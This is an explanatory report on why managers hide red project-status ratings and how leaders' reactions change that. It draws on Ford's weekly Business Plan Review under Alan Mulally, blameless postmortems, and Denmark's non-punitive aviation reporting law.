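# Leadership responses that make red project status safe to report

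## Why people hold back a red report, and what a superior's reaction changes

Organizations that run many projects at once usually track them through status reports. Every week, month or quarter, the person in charge of a project tells a superior whether it is on schedule and within budget, and many organizations summarize the answer with a traffic-light colour. Green means the project is on plan. Yellow, which British and Australian bodies call amber, means it is off plan but the team has a way to fix it. Red means it is off plan and there is no agreed way to recover.

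Status colours are useful only if people choose them honestly, and the person who knows about the trouble often has reasons not to. A superior's first reaction to a red report can change those reasons for the person who made the report and for everyone who saw the reaction. Developers who train AI agents face a similar problem when they decide how to score an agent that admits it failed.

HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, is a well-known case of bad news that did not reach everyone who needed it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* reports that, according to some lawmakers, Congress heard as late as September 2013 that the project was on track. The site opened on October 1 and barely worked for weeks. Yet an outside consulting firm had reportedly given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials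 had reportedly been briefed on it in April.

### What the colours mean in practice

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees the government's largest projects, defines the ratings for its review teams in *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews*. Green means that delivery to time, cost and quality looks highly likely. Amber means that delivery looks feasible, with significant problems that managers can still resolve if they act promptly. Red means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable". On the schedule alone, an amber project is behind but has a realistic plan to catch up, while a red one will probably finish late and need a new official timetable.

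Other bodies define red with numerical thresholds. Under the criteria in *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office on public projects in the Australian state of Victoria, a project is red for cost if it will probably exceed its approved budget by more than 20 percent, and red for time if it will probably run more than six months late. A project that is five months behind with no idea how to catch up would therefore be amber for time in Victoria but red under NISTA's schedule definition. The numerical thresholds still depend on someone's forecast of the project's final cost and completion date.

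The person who has to report a red rating is often the one with the most to lose. According to NISTA's (2026) annual report on 189 major government projects, each project's senior responsible owner (the official who answers for it) submits a rating every quarter. NISTA substitutes its own rating only if it has actively supported or independently reviewed the project in the previous six months. At the end of March 2026, 29 projects were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt.

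An official deciding whether to report red can reasonably expect the rating to bring both help and a good deal of unpleasantness. NISTA writes that a red rating "does not mean failure" and that it triggers deeper and more targeted support. But when one of its reviews ends in red, the report also goes to the department's accounting officer and to the Treasury, a follow-up review comes within 12 weeks, and the reviewers recommend that the project not enter its next phase until it has the major issues under control. Red ratings also reach the public through the press. Highways Magazine (2026) published the number of red projects along with the definition of red, which contains the word "unachievable".

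### The reporter's choice as an inequality

Take a project manager who has just learned that a supplier will deliver a key component three months late. Her next review is on Thursday. She can turn her chart red, or she can leave it green and hope to find another supplier before anyone asks. Four quantities bear on the choice:

- p is the chance, as she sees it, that her superior will punish her for reporting.
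- L is what she loses if that happens, whether through humiliation in the meeting, a bad appraisal or the end of her job.
- s is the chance that the trouble, if she conceals it, surfaces before she has fixed it.
- D is what she loses if it does surface.

Reporting pays when

p × L < s × D

Suppose that L is 20, s is 0.4 and D is 30, with both losses measured in the same units. Concealment then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12, and reporting has an expected loss of 20 × p. She reports if she thinks p, the chance of punishment, is below 60 percent, and otherwise keeps quiet. These numbers are invented for illustration.

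She would lose more by being caught than by being honest (30 against 20), but she may still stay silent because punishment for the report seems likely and exposure seems avoidable. D includes only her own loss. A late component might cost her employer millions, but that affects her decision only to the extent that she bears some of the loss herself.

The chance of exposure matters as much as the superior's temper. If she believes she has plenty of time to fix the problem, s might fall to 0.2, and she speaks only if p is below 0.3. If s rises above two thirds, she reports even when she is certain of punishment. This pattern fits research described in MIT Sloan Management Review, which found that employees were less willing to report a potential problem when they thought there was enough time to correct it. They were also less willing when they believed that they, rather than an outside contractor,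 were responsible, which could mean a higher p or a higher L.

*Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), by Keil, Tiwana, Sainsbury and Sneha, offers more direct support. It proposes that people weigh the overall perceived benefits of reporting against its overall perceived drawbacks, and that other influences on reporting work largely through this difference. Data from 159 experienced IT project managers largely supported the proposal. The study measured what managers intend to do, which may differ from what they actually do, and it doesn't show that anyone multiplies probabilities by losses.

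The inequality leaves out conscience and honest optimism. Some managers report green on a doomed project because they believe it is going well. They are mistaken rather than concealing anything, so a kinder superior will not make their reports more accurate. Deliberate concealment still seems common enough to worry about. In one study, experienced software project managers wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time, and the bias was more often optimistic than pessimistic.

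### How one lenient response moves the belief

Of the four quantities, a superior's reaction changes p most directly. As a simple illustration, the manager might keep a tally. She knows of ten people who brought bad news to the top, and nine of them suffered for it, so her p is 9/10, or 0.9. Then a colleague reports red and nothing bad happens to him. Her p falls to 9/11, or 0.82, which is still above her threshold of 0.6, so she stays silent. A fifth lenient response would bring p to exactly 0.6, where the two sides of the inequality are equal, and only a sixth would get her to speak, by lowering p to 9/16, or 0.56.

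Now suppose the superior is new. The manager still guesses 0.9, since that is how bosses have behaved in this company, but she holds the guess only as firmly as if it rested on two cases, 1.8 of them punished. (Fractional cases are a standard way in Bayesian statistics to express how firmly someone holds a belief.) One lenient response lowers p to 1.8/3, or 0.6. A second lowers it to 1.8/4, or 0.45, which is low enough for her to report. The early weeks of a new boss therefore matter far more than the same weeks under a familiar one, which is one reason the first red chart Alan Mulally saw as Ford's new chief executive in 2006 has attracted so much attention.

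After six lenient cases under the familiar boss, or two under the new one, two punishments would raise p above 0.6 again.

Real people are unlikely to weigh every case equally. They may remember a public reprimand longer than a calm reply, and a calm reply from someone known for rages may look like an act. A more basic problem is that if everyone's p is 0.9, nobody reports, and the superior has no red report to treat leniently. The tally cannot change until someone with different incentives reports, perhaps because her trouble is about to become visible anyway or because she can easily find another job. Waiting for someone brave is a poor solution. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes a consistently negative correlation between how courageous people think a behaviour is and how often it occurs.

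### Four ways to receive a red report

Superiors who don't punish a red report can still respond to it in quite different ways. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations partly by how they treat messengers. In his typology, which DORA's *Generative organizational culture* reproduces for software teams, power-oriented organizations punish messengers, rule-oriented ones neglect them, and performance-oriented ones train them. For project reviews, it helps to distinguish four responses.

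A superior may punish the person who made the report, even if they do so politely. MIT Sloan Management Review quotes an interviewee who wrote many reports about a troubled project and escalated them as far as possible, until the recipients took the interviewee out to lunch, expressed their thanks, and said they no longer needed the interviewee's services.

A superior may **ignore** the report by playing down the problem or moving on to the next item. According to the same article, some executives brushed aside auditors' warnings in this way, and doing so may add to a climate of silence.

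**Neutral acceptance** means the superior records the red status, asks what happens next and neither blames nor praises. Alternatively, the superior may **thank the reporter and help** by providing money, people, a decision or a later deadline.

The basic inequality treats every unpunished report alike and assumes that reporting removes the danger of later exposure. Both assumptions fail if the superior ignores the report, because the problem remains. If it still surfaces with probability 0.4, and the manager's early warning halves her loss to 15, her expected loss from an unpunished report is 0.4 × 15 = 6 instead of zero. If the superior helps, we can suppose she gains 5. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that the threshold for reporting, and the number of unpunished cases needed before she will speak, depend on which response she expects.

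| What she expects if she escapes punishment | She reports if p is below | Cases needed, familiar boss | Cases needed, new boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior ignores the report | 0.43 | 12 | 3 |
| The superior accepts it neutrally | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| The superior thanks her and helps | 0.68 | 4 | 1 |

The exact counts depend on the made-up inputs, but the ordering stays the same as long as being ignored leaves her worse off and getting help leaves her better off. If an executive never raises his voice but also never acts on a warning, the charts may stay green because his staff gain little by telling him about problems, even though they have little to fear from him.

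### Why onlookers learn as well

Most people in an organization have rarely or never brought a superior really bad news, so they have to estimate p from what happened to others. One reason for silence that MIT Sloan Management Review gives is that employees who have watched colleagues suffer for bringing bad news may fear the same treatment.

Managers learn faster how a superior treats red reports when the response comes in a review meeting. If fifteen managers are present when the first red chart appears, all of them see the response, whereas in a private meeting only the reporter does, unless word gets out. Onlookers may reasonably give the case less weight than the reporter does, because they may suspect that he is a favourite or that the delay was clearly a supplier's fault. They can also watch after the meeting to see whether he gets the help the superior promised and whether he still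 has his job months later.

### Psychological safety and voice

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced **psychological safety** as a property of teams whose members share a belief that the team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In a project review, this means that people can admit errors and raise problems without expecting punishment or humiliation. In the terms used above, it is close to a low p shared by the whole group, so it depends heavily on what onlookers learn.

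A superior can insist that a late project recover and still make it psychologically safe to report the delay, by not punishing the manager who revealed it. Boston University's *Psychological Safety* quotes Edmondson's warning that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness", though it is easily misread as niceness. A close-knit group isn't necessarily psychologically safe either, because its members may be less willing to disagree. Edmondson's *The Fearless Organization* (2018) opens with a neonatal nurse who says nothing about a medication that a premature baby needs, because she would have to challenge the treating physician. Edmondson uses the case to argue that silence can be a rational response to the risk a person perceives on the spot, so a silent person isn't necessarily timid.

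Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, trace much of the study of **voice** to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described it as a means of changing an "objectionable state of affairs". Later researchers narrowed the term. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, defines it as informal, discretionary communication to people higher up, intended to bring about improvement or change. She excludes remarks made only to peers and whistleblowing to outsiders.

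A red chart fits that definition imperfectly, since the weekly report is compulsory and formal, although the choice of colour is discretionary. Researchers distinguish between voice that points out problems and voice that offers suggestions, and a red chart clearly belongs to the first kind. Morrison's earlier review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), notes a finding by Liang and colleagues that psychological safety is more strongly related to raising problems than to making suggestions. A superior who hears plenty of ideas in meetings therefore shouldn't assume that people would also tell him about a failing project.

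## Ford's weekly review in 2006: the first red chart and the weeks after it

When Alan Mulally left Boeing to become Ford's chief executive in September 2006, Ford's executives had good reason to keep their charts green. Sellers (2010), in *The “tipping point” in Ford’s turnaround*, quotes Mark Fields, who ran Ford's business in the Americas: "if you reported bad news, you were done". When Fields joined Ford from IBM in 1989, people discouraged him from raising problems at meetings unless his boss approved first, according to McGraw Hill's *The New Heat On Ford* (2007), a reprint of a BusinessWeek article from Mulally's first year.

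Mulally also found that people at Ford took a problem to their boss only once they had a solution. He described this custom years later to Jim Morgan, who had worked in Ford's product development, in an interview for the Lean Enterprise Institute. A manager who followed the custom could show a yellow chart, since yellow means a fix is in hand, but never a red one.

### How the review worked

Ford's division heads had been meeting monthly. Mulally replaced that meeting with a weekly Business Plan Review, which he had also used at Boeing. Every executive had to attend in person or by video and could not send a subordinate.

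Mulally also added more executives to the meeting. In an interview for Fortune's *Fixing up Ford* (2009), he said that only six or seven people had reported to his predecessor, Bill Ford, and that the heads of information technology and human resources were not included. By 2009 the Thursday meeting opened with the four businesses that earned Ford's money (the Americas, Europe, Asia Pacific and the lending arm, Ford Credit), followed by the heads of 12 functions, from product development to government relations.

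The charts used green, yellow and red in the usual sense. *How Mulally Is Making the Complex Simple at Ford* (McElroy, 2012) describes the later routine, in which 17 officers had a few minutes each within a two-hour meeting and any figure that had changed since the previous week appeared in dark blue. If a problem needed discussion, the people concerned took it to a separate session straight afterwards, so an executive with a red chart didn't have to defend it at length in front of all his colleagues.

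The review also made trouble harder to hide. Mulally required every operating group to share its financial data with all the others, which was so unusual at Ford that three executives phoned him to check they had heard correctly. According to McElroy, where two areas overlapped, such as the Americas and product development, their executives had to agree on the colour before the meeting, so neither could keep a doubtful chart green alone.

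By 2009, 280 performance charts covered the walls of two rooms next to the meeting room, with a big photograph of the executive in charge of each area. Notes of a 2010 talk in TIMnovate's *Global Crisis/ Innovation Management* (2010) record how Mulally separated the person from the problem: "you're not red, the issue you're working on is red". The photographs probably weakened that separation a little, because they linked each area's results to an executive.

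### What Mulally allowed and what he punished

Several of the rules protected the person reporting. Mulally banned phones, side conversations, and the thick binders that executives used to bring so that they could answer any question. He told Fortune that he was not going to grind people with questions to humiliate them. If they didn't have an answer, they could bring it the following week. This was a significant concession at Ford. After one executive had talked for several minutes around a question he plainly couldn't answer, Fields explained to Mulally that "I don't know" wasn't in Ford's vocabulary.

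Mulally also forbade jokes at anybody else's expense. He told Morgan that people who expect to be the target of a joke will not be open about the real status of their work. Even a leader who follows every other rule of calm listening can discourage honest reports by letting colleagues joke about them.

Executives could lose their jobs for breaking the rules. Mulally told Fortune that he had removed vice presidents because they couldn't stop talking during the meeting. He told Morgan that he was more patient with people who were technically strong but worked badly with others. Their managers explained the expected behaviour and gave them two performance periods to change. He claimed that more than 80 percent changed and that the rest chose to leave. Ford also made teamwork a criterion in its performance appraisals, according to the company's *Working as One Team*.

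*How Ford bounced back* (Taylor, 2012), a review of Detroit News reporter Bryce Hoffman's book *American Icon* (2012), describes harsher cases that Hoffman found. Mulally eliminated the job of one executive who refused to follow his direction and pushed another into early retirement for working badly with others.

Under Mulally, executives no longer risked a penalty for admitting trouble, but they did risk one for mistreating colleagues or refusing to cooperate. The distinction may not always be clear to a subordinate. Someone who can safely report that a plan is running late may still worry that calling the plan itself wrong will make him look uncooperative.

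### The red chart, week by week

Mulally gave Morgan the most detailed account of what happened next. He said the review was going well, except that all of its roughly 300 charts were green while Ford was forecasting a $17 billion loss for the year. He recalled that Ford then lost that much, although McKinsey's *Leading in the 21st century* puts the 2006 loss at $12.7 billion. The two figures may measure different things, but all-green charts made no sense with either loss. Mulally stopped the meeting a couple of times to ask whether anything was going badly, and the executives looked at the floor.

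Fields had a problem with the Edge, a new crossover that Ford was about to launch from its plant in Oakville, Canada. A lift actuator was faulty, production had stopped, and 10,000 vehicles were sitting outside. The day before the next review, he told his team that this was probably one of the red things Mulally kept talking about. One of his vice presidents agreed to colour the chart red, wished him luck and said it had been nice to know him.

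At the review, the executives went through green charts until the red one came up. Mulally began to clap. He says the others expected two large men to come in and take Fields away. Mulally asked whether anyone had thoughts that might help. Derrick Kuzak, the head of product development, had seen the fault before and promised to send technical data right away. Bennie Fowler, who led quality, also made a constructive comment. Joe Hinrichs, who led manufacturing, said he would send manufacturing engineers to Oakville to replace the parts once there was a solution. (The published transcript has "Derek Cusack" for Kuzak and "Joe Hendricks" for Hinrichs.) The exchange took eight or nine seconds, and the meeting moved on to the remaining charts, which were green.

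A week later only Fields's chart was red, and his colleagues were surprised to see him still there. The week after that, his chart was yellow because the team had found a solution. It turned green in "the next week or so", and the vehicles began to ship. At the following review, the whole set of 300 charts finally looked like a rainbow, as Mulally put it, with many greens but also a lot of yellows and reds. By this account, about four weeks passed after Fields admitted a problem before anyone else did.

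### What the other executives could learn from each part

Mulally's applause was the fastest signal and the easiest to misread. By his account, the people in the room thought it meant Fields was about to be removed. Clapping commits a chief executive to nothing, and it can be sarcastic. When he told the story to Fortune, Mulally remembered adding that he appreciated the "clear visibility", which would at least have made clear that he was praising the disclosure and not the delay.

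The help was more convincing because Hinrichs was giving up engineers' time to work on a problem assigned to Fields on the chart. The offers also came from people who might once have gained from a rival's embarrassment. Fortune described a management culture of sharp elbows and turf battles in which the tough guys won. Someone watching could conclude that a red chart would bring him data and staff, and that his peers would not use it against him. But Mulally had just asked for help in front of everyone, so people may have answered quickly as much out of obedience as goodwill.

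Eight seconds was too short for the other executives to see that Fields would not be punished. They saw it the following Thursday, when he was back in his seat. His chart was still red, which was a separate test of Mulally, because a boss may forgive a problem when he first hears about it but lose patience if it is still there a week later. When the chart turned yellow and then green, the other executives also learned that the promised help had been real.

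If the slow version is right, applause and offers of help were not enough to persuade the other executives. They would have waited until they saw that Fields still had his job and the Edge was shipping, which is consistent with people revising a firm belief about bosses gradually. It is impossible to tell which of these things persuaded them, because they saw all of them in a single case.

The other executives also had reason to treat that case as special. Ten thousand parked vehicles and a stopped launch are hard to conceal for long, so Fields had less to lose by reporting the problem than someone whose trouble was still hidden. Mulally's kindness to Fields was therefore weak evidence of how he would treat an executive who could have kept quiet for another six months.

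### Where the accounts differ

Mulally told this story often, and Fields and several journalists told it too. Chicago Boyz's *Corporate Culture, George Westinghouse, and Ford’s New CEO* quotes at length the version in journalist Bill Vlasic's book *Once Upon a Car*. SupplyChainBrain has a short version. Mulally also told the story to students, as reported in MIT Sloan's *Retired Ford chief Alan Mulally on automaker’s dark days and new future*, and to executives, as reported in Chief Executive's *Alan Mulally On The Power Of Transparency*. In all of these versions, Fields was the first to admit trouble and Mulally clapped. The table shows where they differ. A dash means that the version gives no detail on the point.

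| Version | The trouble | Fields's place in the meeting | When other charts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulally, in Fortune (2009) | Rear lift gate | First | The next week |
| Fields, in Sellers (2010) | A problem with the Edge launch | — | — |
| SupplyChainBrain | A defective part | — | — |
| Vlasic, in Chicago Boyz | An unexplained glitch in some vehicles | First | — |
| Mulally to Morgan, for the Lean Enterprise Institute | Lift actuator | After a run of green charts | About four weeks later |
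| Mulally, in MIT Sloan | — | — | The next week |
| Mulally, in Chief Executive | A production issue in Canada | — | The next week |

Most of these differences are harmless. The lift actuator presumably belonged to the lift gate, and it hardly matters whether Fields spoke first or tenth. Vlasic adds that Fields could have shipped the vehicles that worked, restarted production and hoped to find the glitch along the way. Fields decided to delay the launch instead, which led to the red chart. Vlasic also writes that Fields thought "I'm going to get killed here" as he sat down next to Mulally, and felt that people were moving their chairs away from him. Fields also described people moving their chairs away when he told the story at a Yale conference in 2010.

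The disagreement about timing matters much more. If the other charts changed the very next week, a few seconds of warmth from the chief executive were enough to undo habits that had taken decades to form. If it took four weeks, the executives wanted to see the consequences first, and a leader who claps but doesn't follow up should expect much less change. Three of Mulally's own accounts, including the one closest to the events, support the one-week version. The four-week version is more detailed, and Mulally told it to someone who had been at Ford and who agreed when Mulally reminded him of the rainbow. People also tend to leave out uneventful weeks when they shorten an anecdote. These reasons make the four-week version somewhat more believable, though stories can also gain detail over the years.

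The dialogue is not reliable as a transcript. In Fortune's version, Mulally reminds his team that Ford "lost a few billion dollars last year". The meeting took place in 2006, and Ford had apparently made a profit in 2005, since Michigan Public's *How Ford's CEO Helped Restore The 'American Icon'* describes the company's 2009 profit as its first annual profit since 2005. In later versions, the line is a forecast of a $17 billion loss.

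### How much the case can show

The two main witnesses, Mulally and Fields, both had a stake in the story. Mulally made a second career of giving talks on the management system it illustrates, and the story portrays Fields as brave for going first. Fields told it again on the radio shortly before he became chief executive in July 2014 (Samilton, *Hear Mark Fields describe the day Ford's dysfunctional culture began to crumble*).

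According to Taylor, Ford chose Hoffman from among many writers and gave him unique access without controlling what he wrote. Taylor thinks the book is not hagiography, and points to its treatment of Mulally's pay. Indie Auto disagrees and complains that the book never meaningfully criticizes Mulally's regime. Whatever his intentions, a writer who depends on executives for his material will hear most from those who stayed and prospered, and those who left might have described the Thursday meetings differently.

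A little evidence comes from the time. In December 2006, Mulally took Ford's directors into a "war room" with red, yellow and green papers on its four walls, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal article in The Auto Channel's *Ford Boss Outlines Radical Overhaul* (2006). MediaPost's summary of the same article adds that Mulally had prodded the heads of Ford's units to post their results there. So some charts at Ford were not green within about three and a half months of his arrival.

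The red charts at the weekly review showed Ford's falling share of the American market, its North American financial forecast and its disadvantage in material costs. It was public knowledge that Ford's market share had dropped from 25 to 16 percent since 1995. Colouring such a chart red takes much less courage than admitting that a launch is in trouble when nobody else has noticed. Nobody seems to have published weekly counts of reds and yellows, or compared the colours with how the projects turned out. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the colours had become more accurate.

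Even if they had, the applause would not be the only possible explanation. The review's rules made concealment riskier, because more people saw the data and colleagues had to agree on shared colours. Hoffman explains in the Michigan Public interview that Mulally also tied executives' bonuses to the results of the whole company instead of their own divisions, which gave them a financial reason to help each other. Mulally, their new boss, also kept asking in front of everyone why nothing was red. He told Morgan that a red was "expected". An ambitious executive could have responded by colouring a harmless item red, which would have made the charts look more honest without revealing a serious problem.

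Ford's recovery doesn't show whether candid reviews worked either, because so much else was happening that nobody can say how much they contributed. The company lost $2.7 billion in 2007 and $14.7 billion in 2008, after the red chart, and returned to annual profits in 2009. By then it had cut tens of thousands of jobs, begun selling brands such as Jaguar and Land Rover, and borrowed more than $23 billion just before credit became scarce. Mulally completed that loan, but his predecessors had begun to arrange it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Alan Mulally rescued Ford* (2012). Meloni maintains in *Next chapter begins at Ford Motor Company* that the turnaround plan Mulally carried out was originally Fields's. Candid reviews may still have helped Ford spot trouble sooner, and Lewis Booth, the chief financial officer, told Fortune in 2009 that they did.

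### Engineers who stayed silent under Mulally

The Thursday meeting was for a handful of top executives at a company that had about 205,000 employees in 2009. Mulally hoped the habit would spread to lower levels of the company. According to McElroy, each officer brought an employee as a guest to every review, and about 5,000 people had sat in by 2012. Mulally told him that most of these guests started similar reviews of their own.

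That doesn't seem to have helped the engineers who worked on the DPS6, an automatic transmission that Ford introduced in two small cars, the Fiesta and Focus, in 2011 and 2012. The cars were central to Mulally's strategy of selling the same models worldwide. Drivers complained of shaking, stalling and uneven acceleration. Seven current and former employees later told the Detroit Free Press that people throughout engineering and product development had known about the problems and kept quiet, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Ford workers break their silence on faulty transmissions*. Curbside Classic quotes an engineer from the same investigation, who said that when a manager had an idea, "people would be afraid to say no".

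Other engineers did speak up. "We'd raise our hands and be told, 'Don't be naysayers,'" one said, according to The Truth About Cars (2019). He added that anyone who asked questions later was accused of mutiny. Jalopnik's *Ford Knew How Defective Its Fiesta and Focus Transmissions Were for Years* recounts that an engineer wrote in 2010, before the cars went on sale, that the gearbox "MUST BE IMPROVED". It also cites a confidential 2012 Ford analysis, obtained by the Free Press, in which Ford acknowledged that it had rushed the cars into production and taken shortcuts to save money, apparently at the expense of quality procedures that Mulally had introduced.

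Ford disputes much of this. In a statement in CarGuide.PH (2019), the company says that the transmission completed extensive testing before launch and that the vehicles have proven safe. The employees were also speaking years later, during a class-action lawsuit, and most of those quoted were anonymous. But the engineer's note and the internal analysis date from Mulally's time at Ford, so it is hard to dismiss the whole story as hindsight.

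The case fits the earlier worry about people who question the plan itself. The expected behaviours Mulally listed for Morgan included proposing a plan, being positive and finding a way. A manager with a late component can do that, but an engineer who believes that a car should not go on sale with a particular transmission has no positive plan to propose, or at least none that his boss wants to hear. We can only guess whether Ford's managers used those behaviours against the engineers. The case does suggest that an executive could safely show red on Thursday while someone several levels below him still couldn't get a warning past his own manager.

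### After Fields took over

Fields took over the Thursday review when he became chief operating officer, a promotion that Ford announced in November 2012, according to Fortune (2012). McElroy thought the change in Ford's culture would probably be permanent, but Taylor wrote that the true test would be whether Mulally's practices lasted after he left.

Fields was chief executive from July 2014 until May 2017, when Ford's board pushed him out, and most accounts of the mood under him date from the days around his departure. Gardner Business Media reported that critics said he had let infighting and turf battles return. Jalopnik's *Ford CEO Mark Fields Fired In Management Shakeup* quotes an insider who told Forbes that without Mulally it was "back to the inmates running the asylum". Meloni, a business editor at a Detroit television station, took Bill Ford's comments on the change to mean that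 decisions were again getting stuck in separate divisions and that executives were more loyal to their patrons than to the company.

*Ex-Ford CEO Fields Tried to Oust Top Executive Before Being Fired* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) cites unnamed sources who said that Fields, shortly before his own dismissal, asked the board for permission to fire Hinrichs to relieve scrutiny of his own performance. Hinrichs had offered his engineers' help when Fields showed the first red chart. If the report is true, Fields was prepared to shift blame onto someone who had helped him, although he had benefited most from a no-blame response himself.

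All of this is indirect evidence about candour, because none of these reports describes what executives showed at the Thursday reviews. People explaining why a chief executive has just lost his job are also likely to remember the worst. Executives may have kept marking projects red while fighting each other over everything else, or they may have gone back to marking them green. Nobody seems to have published an account of the reviews held since Jim Hackett succeeded Fields in 2017, so it is also unclear how executives have used the colours since then.

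## Other organizations that protected or punished the person who reported

Ford's first red chart is one of several well-known stories in which a leader rewards someone for admitting a failure. Such stories are hard to learn much from because each describes a single event and the leader is often the main witness. Air traffic control offers better evidence because error reports were counted both in Denmark, which made reporting safer, and in the Netherlands, where prosecutors made it riskier.

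### Champagne for an engineer, a commendation for a sailor

In the 1950s, Wernher von Braun led the team that developed the Redstone missile for the US Army. As the story is usually told, one Redstone went out of control, and an engineer said he might have caused a short circuit while testing it before launch. Checks showed that he was right, which spared the team an expensive redesign, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. Later writers usually trace the story to a 1956 article on teamwork by von Braun. The article appeared soon after the event, but the source is again a leader whom the story flatters. The story also doesn't show whether von Braun would have sent champagne to an engineer whose confession had not explained the failure.

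The other story takes place on an aircraft carrier, where a jet engine can suck in a loose tool from the deck and be wrecked. A sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool. His superiors diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for it, and they commended him at a ceremony the next day. Management writers credit the story to *The Arrogance of Optimism*, a 1988 working paper by the political scientists Landau and Chisholm that appeared in a journal in 1995. The usual version doesn't include the sailor's name or a date, so it is even harder to check than the champagne story.

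Carrier officers could plausibly behave this way. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes a commanding officer who said that a hundred things he couldn't control "could go wrong and wreck my career". Such a captain badly needs sailors to tell him about mistakes he can't see. But nobody collects stories about sailors who admitted a mistake and were reprimanded, so we can't infer from these two incidents how often leaders respond well or whether anyone else spoke up afterwards.

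### How a blameless review runs

Some software companies hold a blameless review, which engineers often call a postmortem, after every serious failure. They are trying to make a calm response routine, whereas a gift such as a bottle of champagne rewards one person once. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in a 2012 essay, and Google's engineers gave it a chapter in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016).

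Suppose an engineer deletes a live customer database because he believes he is working on a test copy. The review would then run roughly like this:

1. The company has decided in advance which incidents call for a review, and any loss of data is one of them. The engineer therefore has no reason to take the invitation as an accusation.
2. Once the service is working again, the people involved build a timeline. The engineer describes what he did and when, what he saw on his screen, what he expected to happen and what he was assuming.
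3. The group asks why the command looked sensible to him at that moment. Perhaps the test and live databases had almost identical names.
4. Someone writes up the damage, the causes and a list of repairs, and each repair gets an owner. "Be more careful" doesn't count as a repair, whereas a second confirmation before anyone can delete a live database does.
5. Experienced colleagues check the draft for gaps, and the company circulates it so that other teams can fix the same weakness.

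Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out details that only he knows. The company then repairs the wrong thing, and the failure happens again.

Google's book also describes an engineer whose software release took down an important service for four minutes. Thousands of colleagues and the founders applauded him when he described the incident at a company-wide meeting. He also received two bonuses, but these recognized how quickly he had reversed the change, so they don't show how Google treats someone who admits a mistake and has no fix. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and they explain how reviews should be run but don't report how many more failures people admitted.

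Air traffic investigators work in much the same way. At Naviair, which runs air traffic control in Denmark, investigators collect voice and radar recordings, interview the controller face to face and write a report within ten weeks that recommends changes. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains that the controller's original report goes into a locked compartment that only the investigators can open. At a software company, by contrast, colleagues usually know who typed the command. Secrecy protects the reporter better, but it prevents his colleagues from seeing that he came to no harm. Naviair partly makes up for this by discussing investigated incidents with all its controllers, in groups, twice a year.

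Ron Westrum's typology, which sorts organizations by whether they shoot, neglect or train their messengers, also describes how they respond to failure. A power-oriented or "pathological" organization looks for a scapegoat, a rule-oriented or "bureaucratic" one seeks justice, and a performance-oriented or "generative" one starts an inquiry, which is what a blameless review is. The labels are less useful for predicting how a particular person will be treated, because the same organization may treat messengers differently at different levels, as Ford apparently did, and because outsiders such as journalists and prosecutors can punish someone whose employer would not.

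### Denmark protects its reporters

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal to outsiders what people had written in their safety reports. Christensen (2007), one of the regulator's directors, recalls in the talk *Learning from Incidents* that airlines reproached the regulator and that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Christensen mentions no prosecutions, so the prospect of publicity may have been enough to deter people from reporting.

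Air traffic controllers were reporting very little, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of airlines, unions, regulators and air traffic providers that collected examples of good reporting systems. Controllers were particularly reluctant to report a loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow) if they were partly at fault. In 2000, the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to make its case. Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

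Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes the reporting system that the country put into effect in August 2001. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety problems. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It is an offence for an official to disclose a report or for a professional to fail to make one.

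In the inequality from the beginning of this report, the law lowers p, the chance of punishment for reporting, almost to zero in ordinary cases. It also raises both s, the chance of exposure for staying silent, and D, the loss from exposure. If two aircraft come too close, both the pilot and the controller must report it. If the pilot reports and the controller doesn't, the controller has no immunity and can be fined.

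Reporting can still hurt a controller at Naviair, which may retrain him, limit the positions he works or take away his certification. Investigators give management his name if they doubt his competence. Naviair says it never takes these measures as punishment, but a controller who loses his job may feel punished anyway.

The numbers rose after the law, but by very different amounts depending on what people counted:

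| What people counted | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | about 15 a year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | about 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year |
| Operational reports, the kind pilots file | — | up by more than 75 percent |

Controllers filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours, more than in a whole year under the old system. But the jump from 15 to 980 reports greatly exaggerates the gain in candour. The psychologist Hudson points out in *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation. The new rules also covered departures from procedure and failures of radios, radar and data systems, and a controller can report a broken radio without admitting a mistake. Reports of losses of separation alone roughly tripled.

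That is still a large increase, and it concerns the events controllers had most reason to hide. The true number of losses may also have risen, but it is unlikely to have tripled within a year or two.

The increase in pilots' reports may be less impressive than it looks, because Denmark doesn't say which year it is measured from. If that year was 1998, when reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, a 75 percent increase would bring them back to only about 88 percent of that level. The law would then mainly have reversed the drop caused by the forced disclosure.

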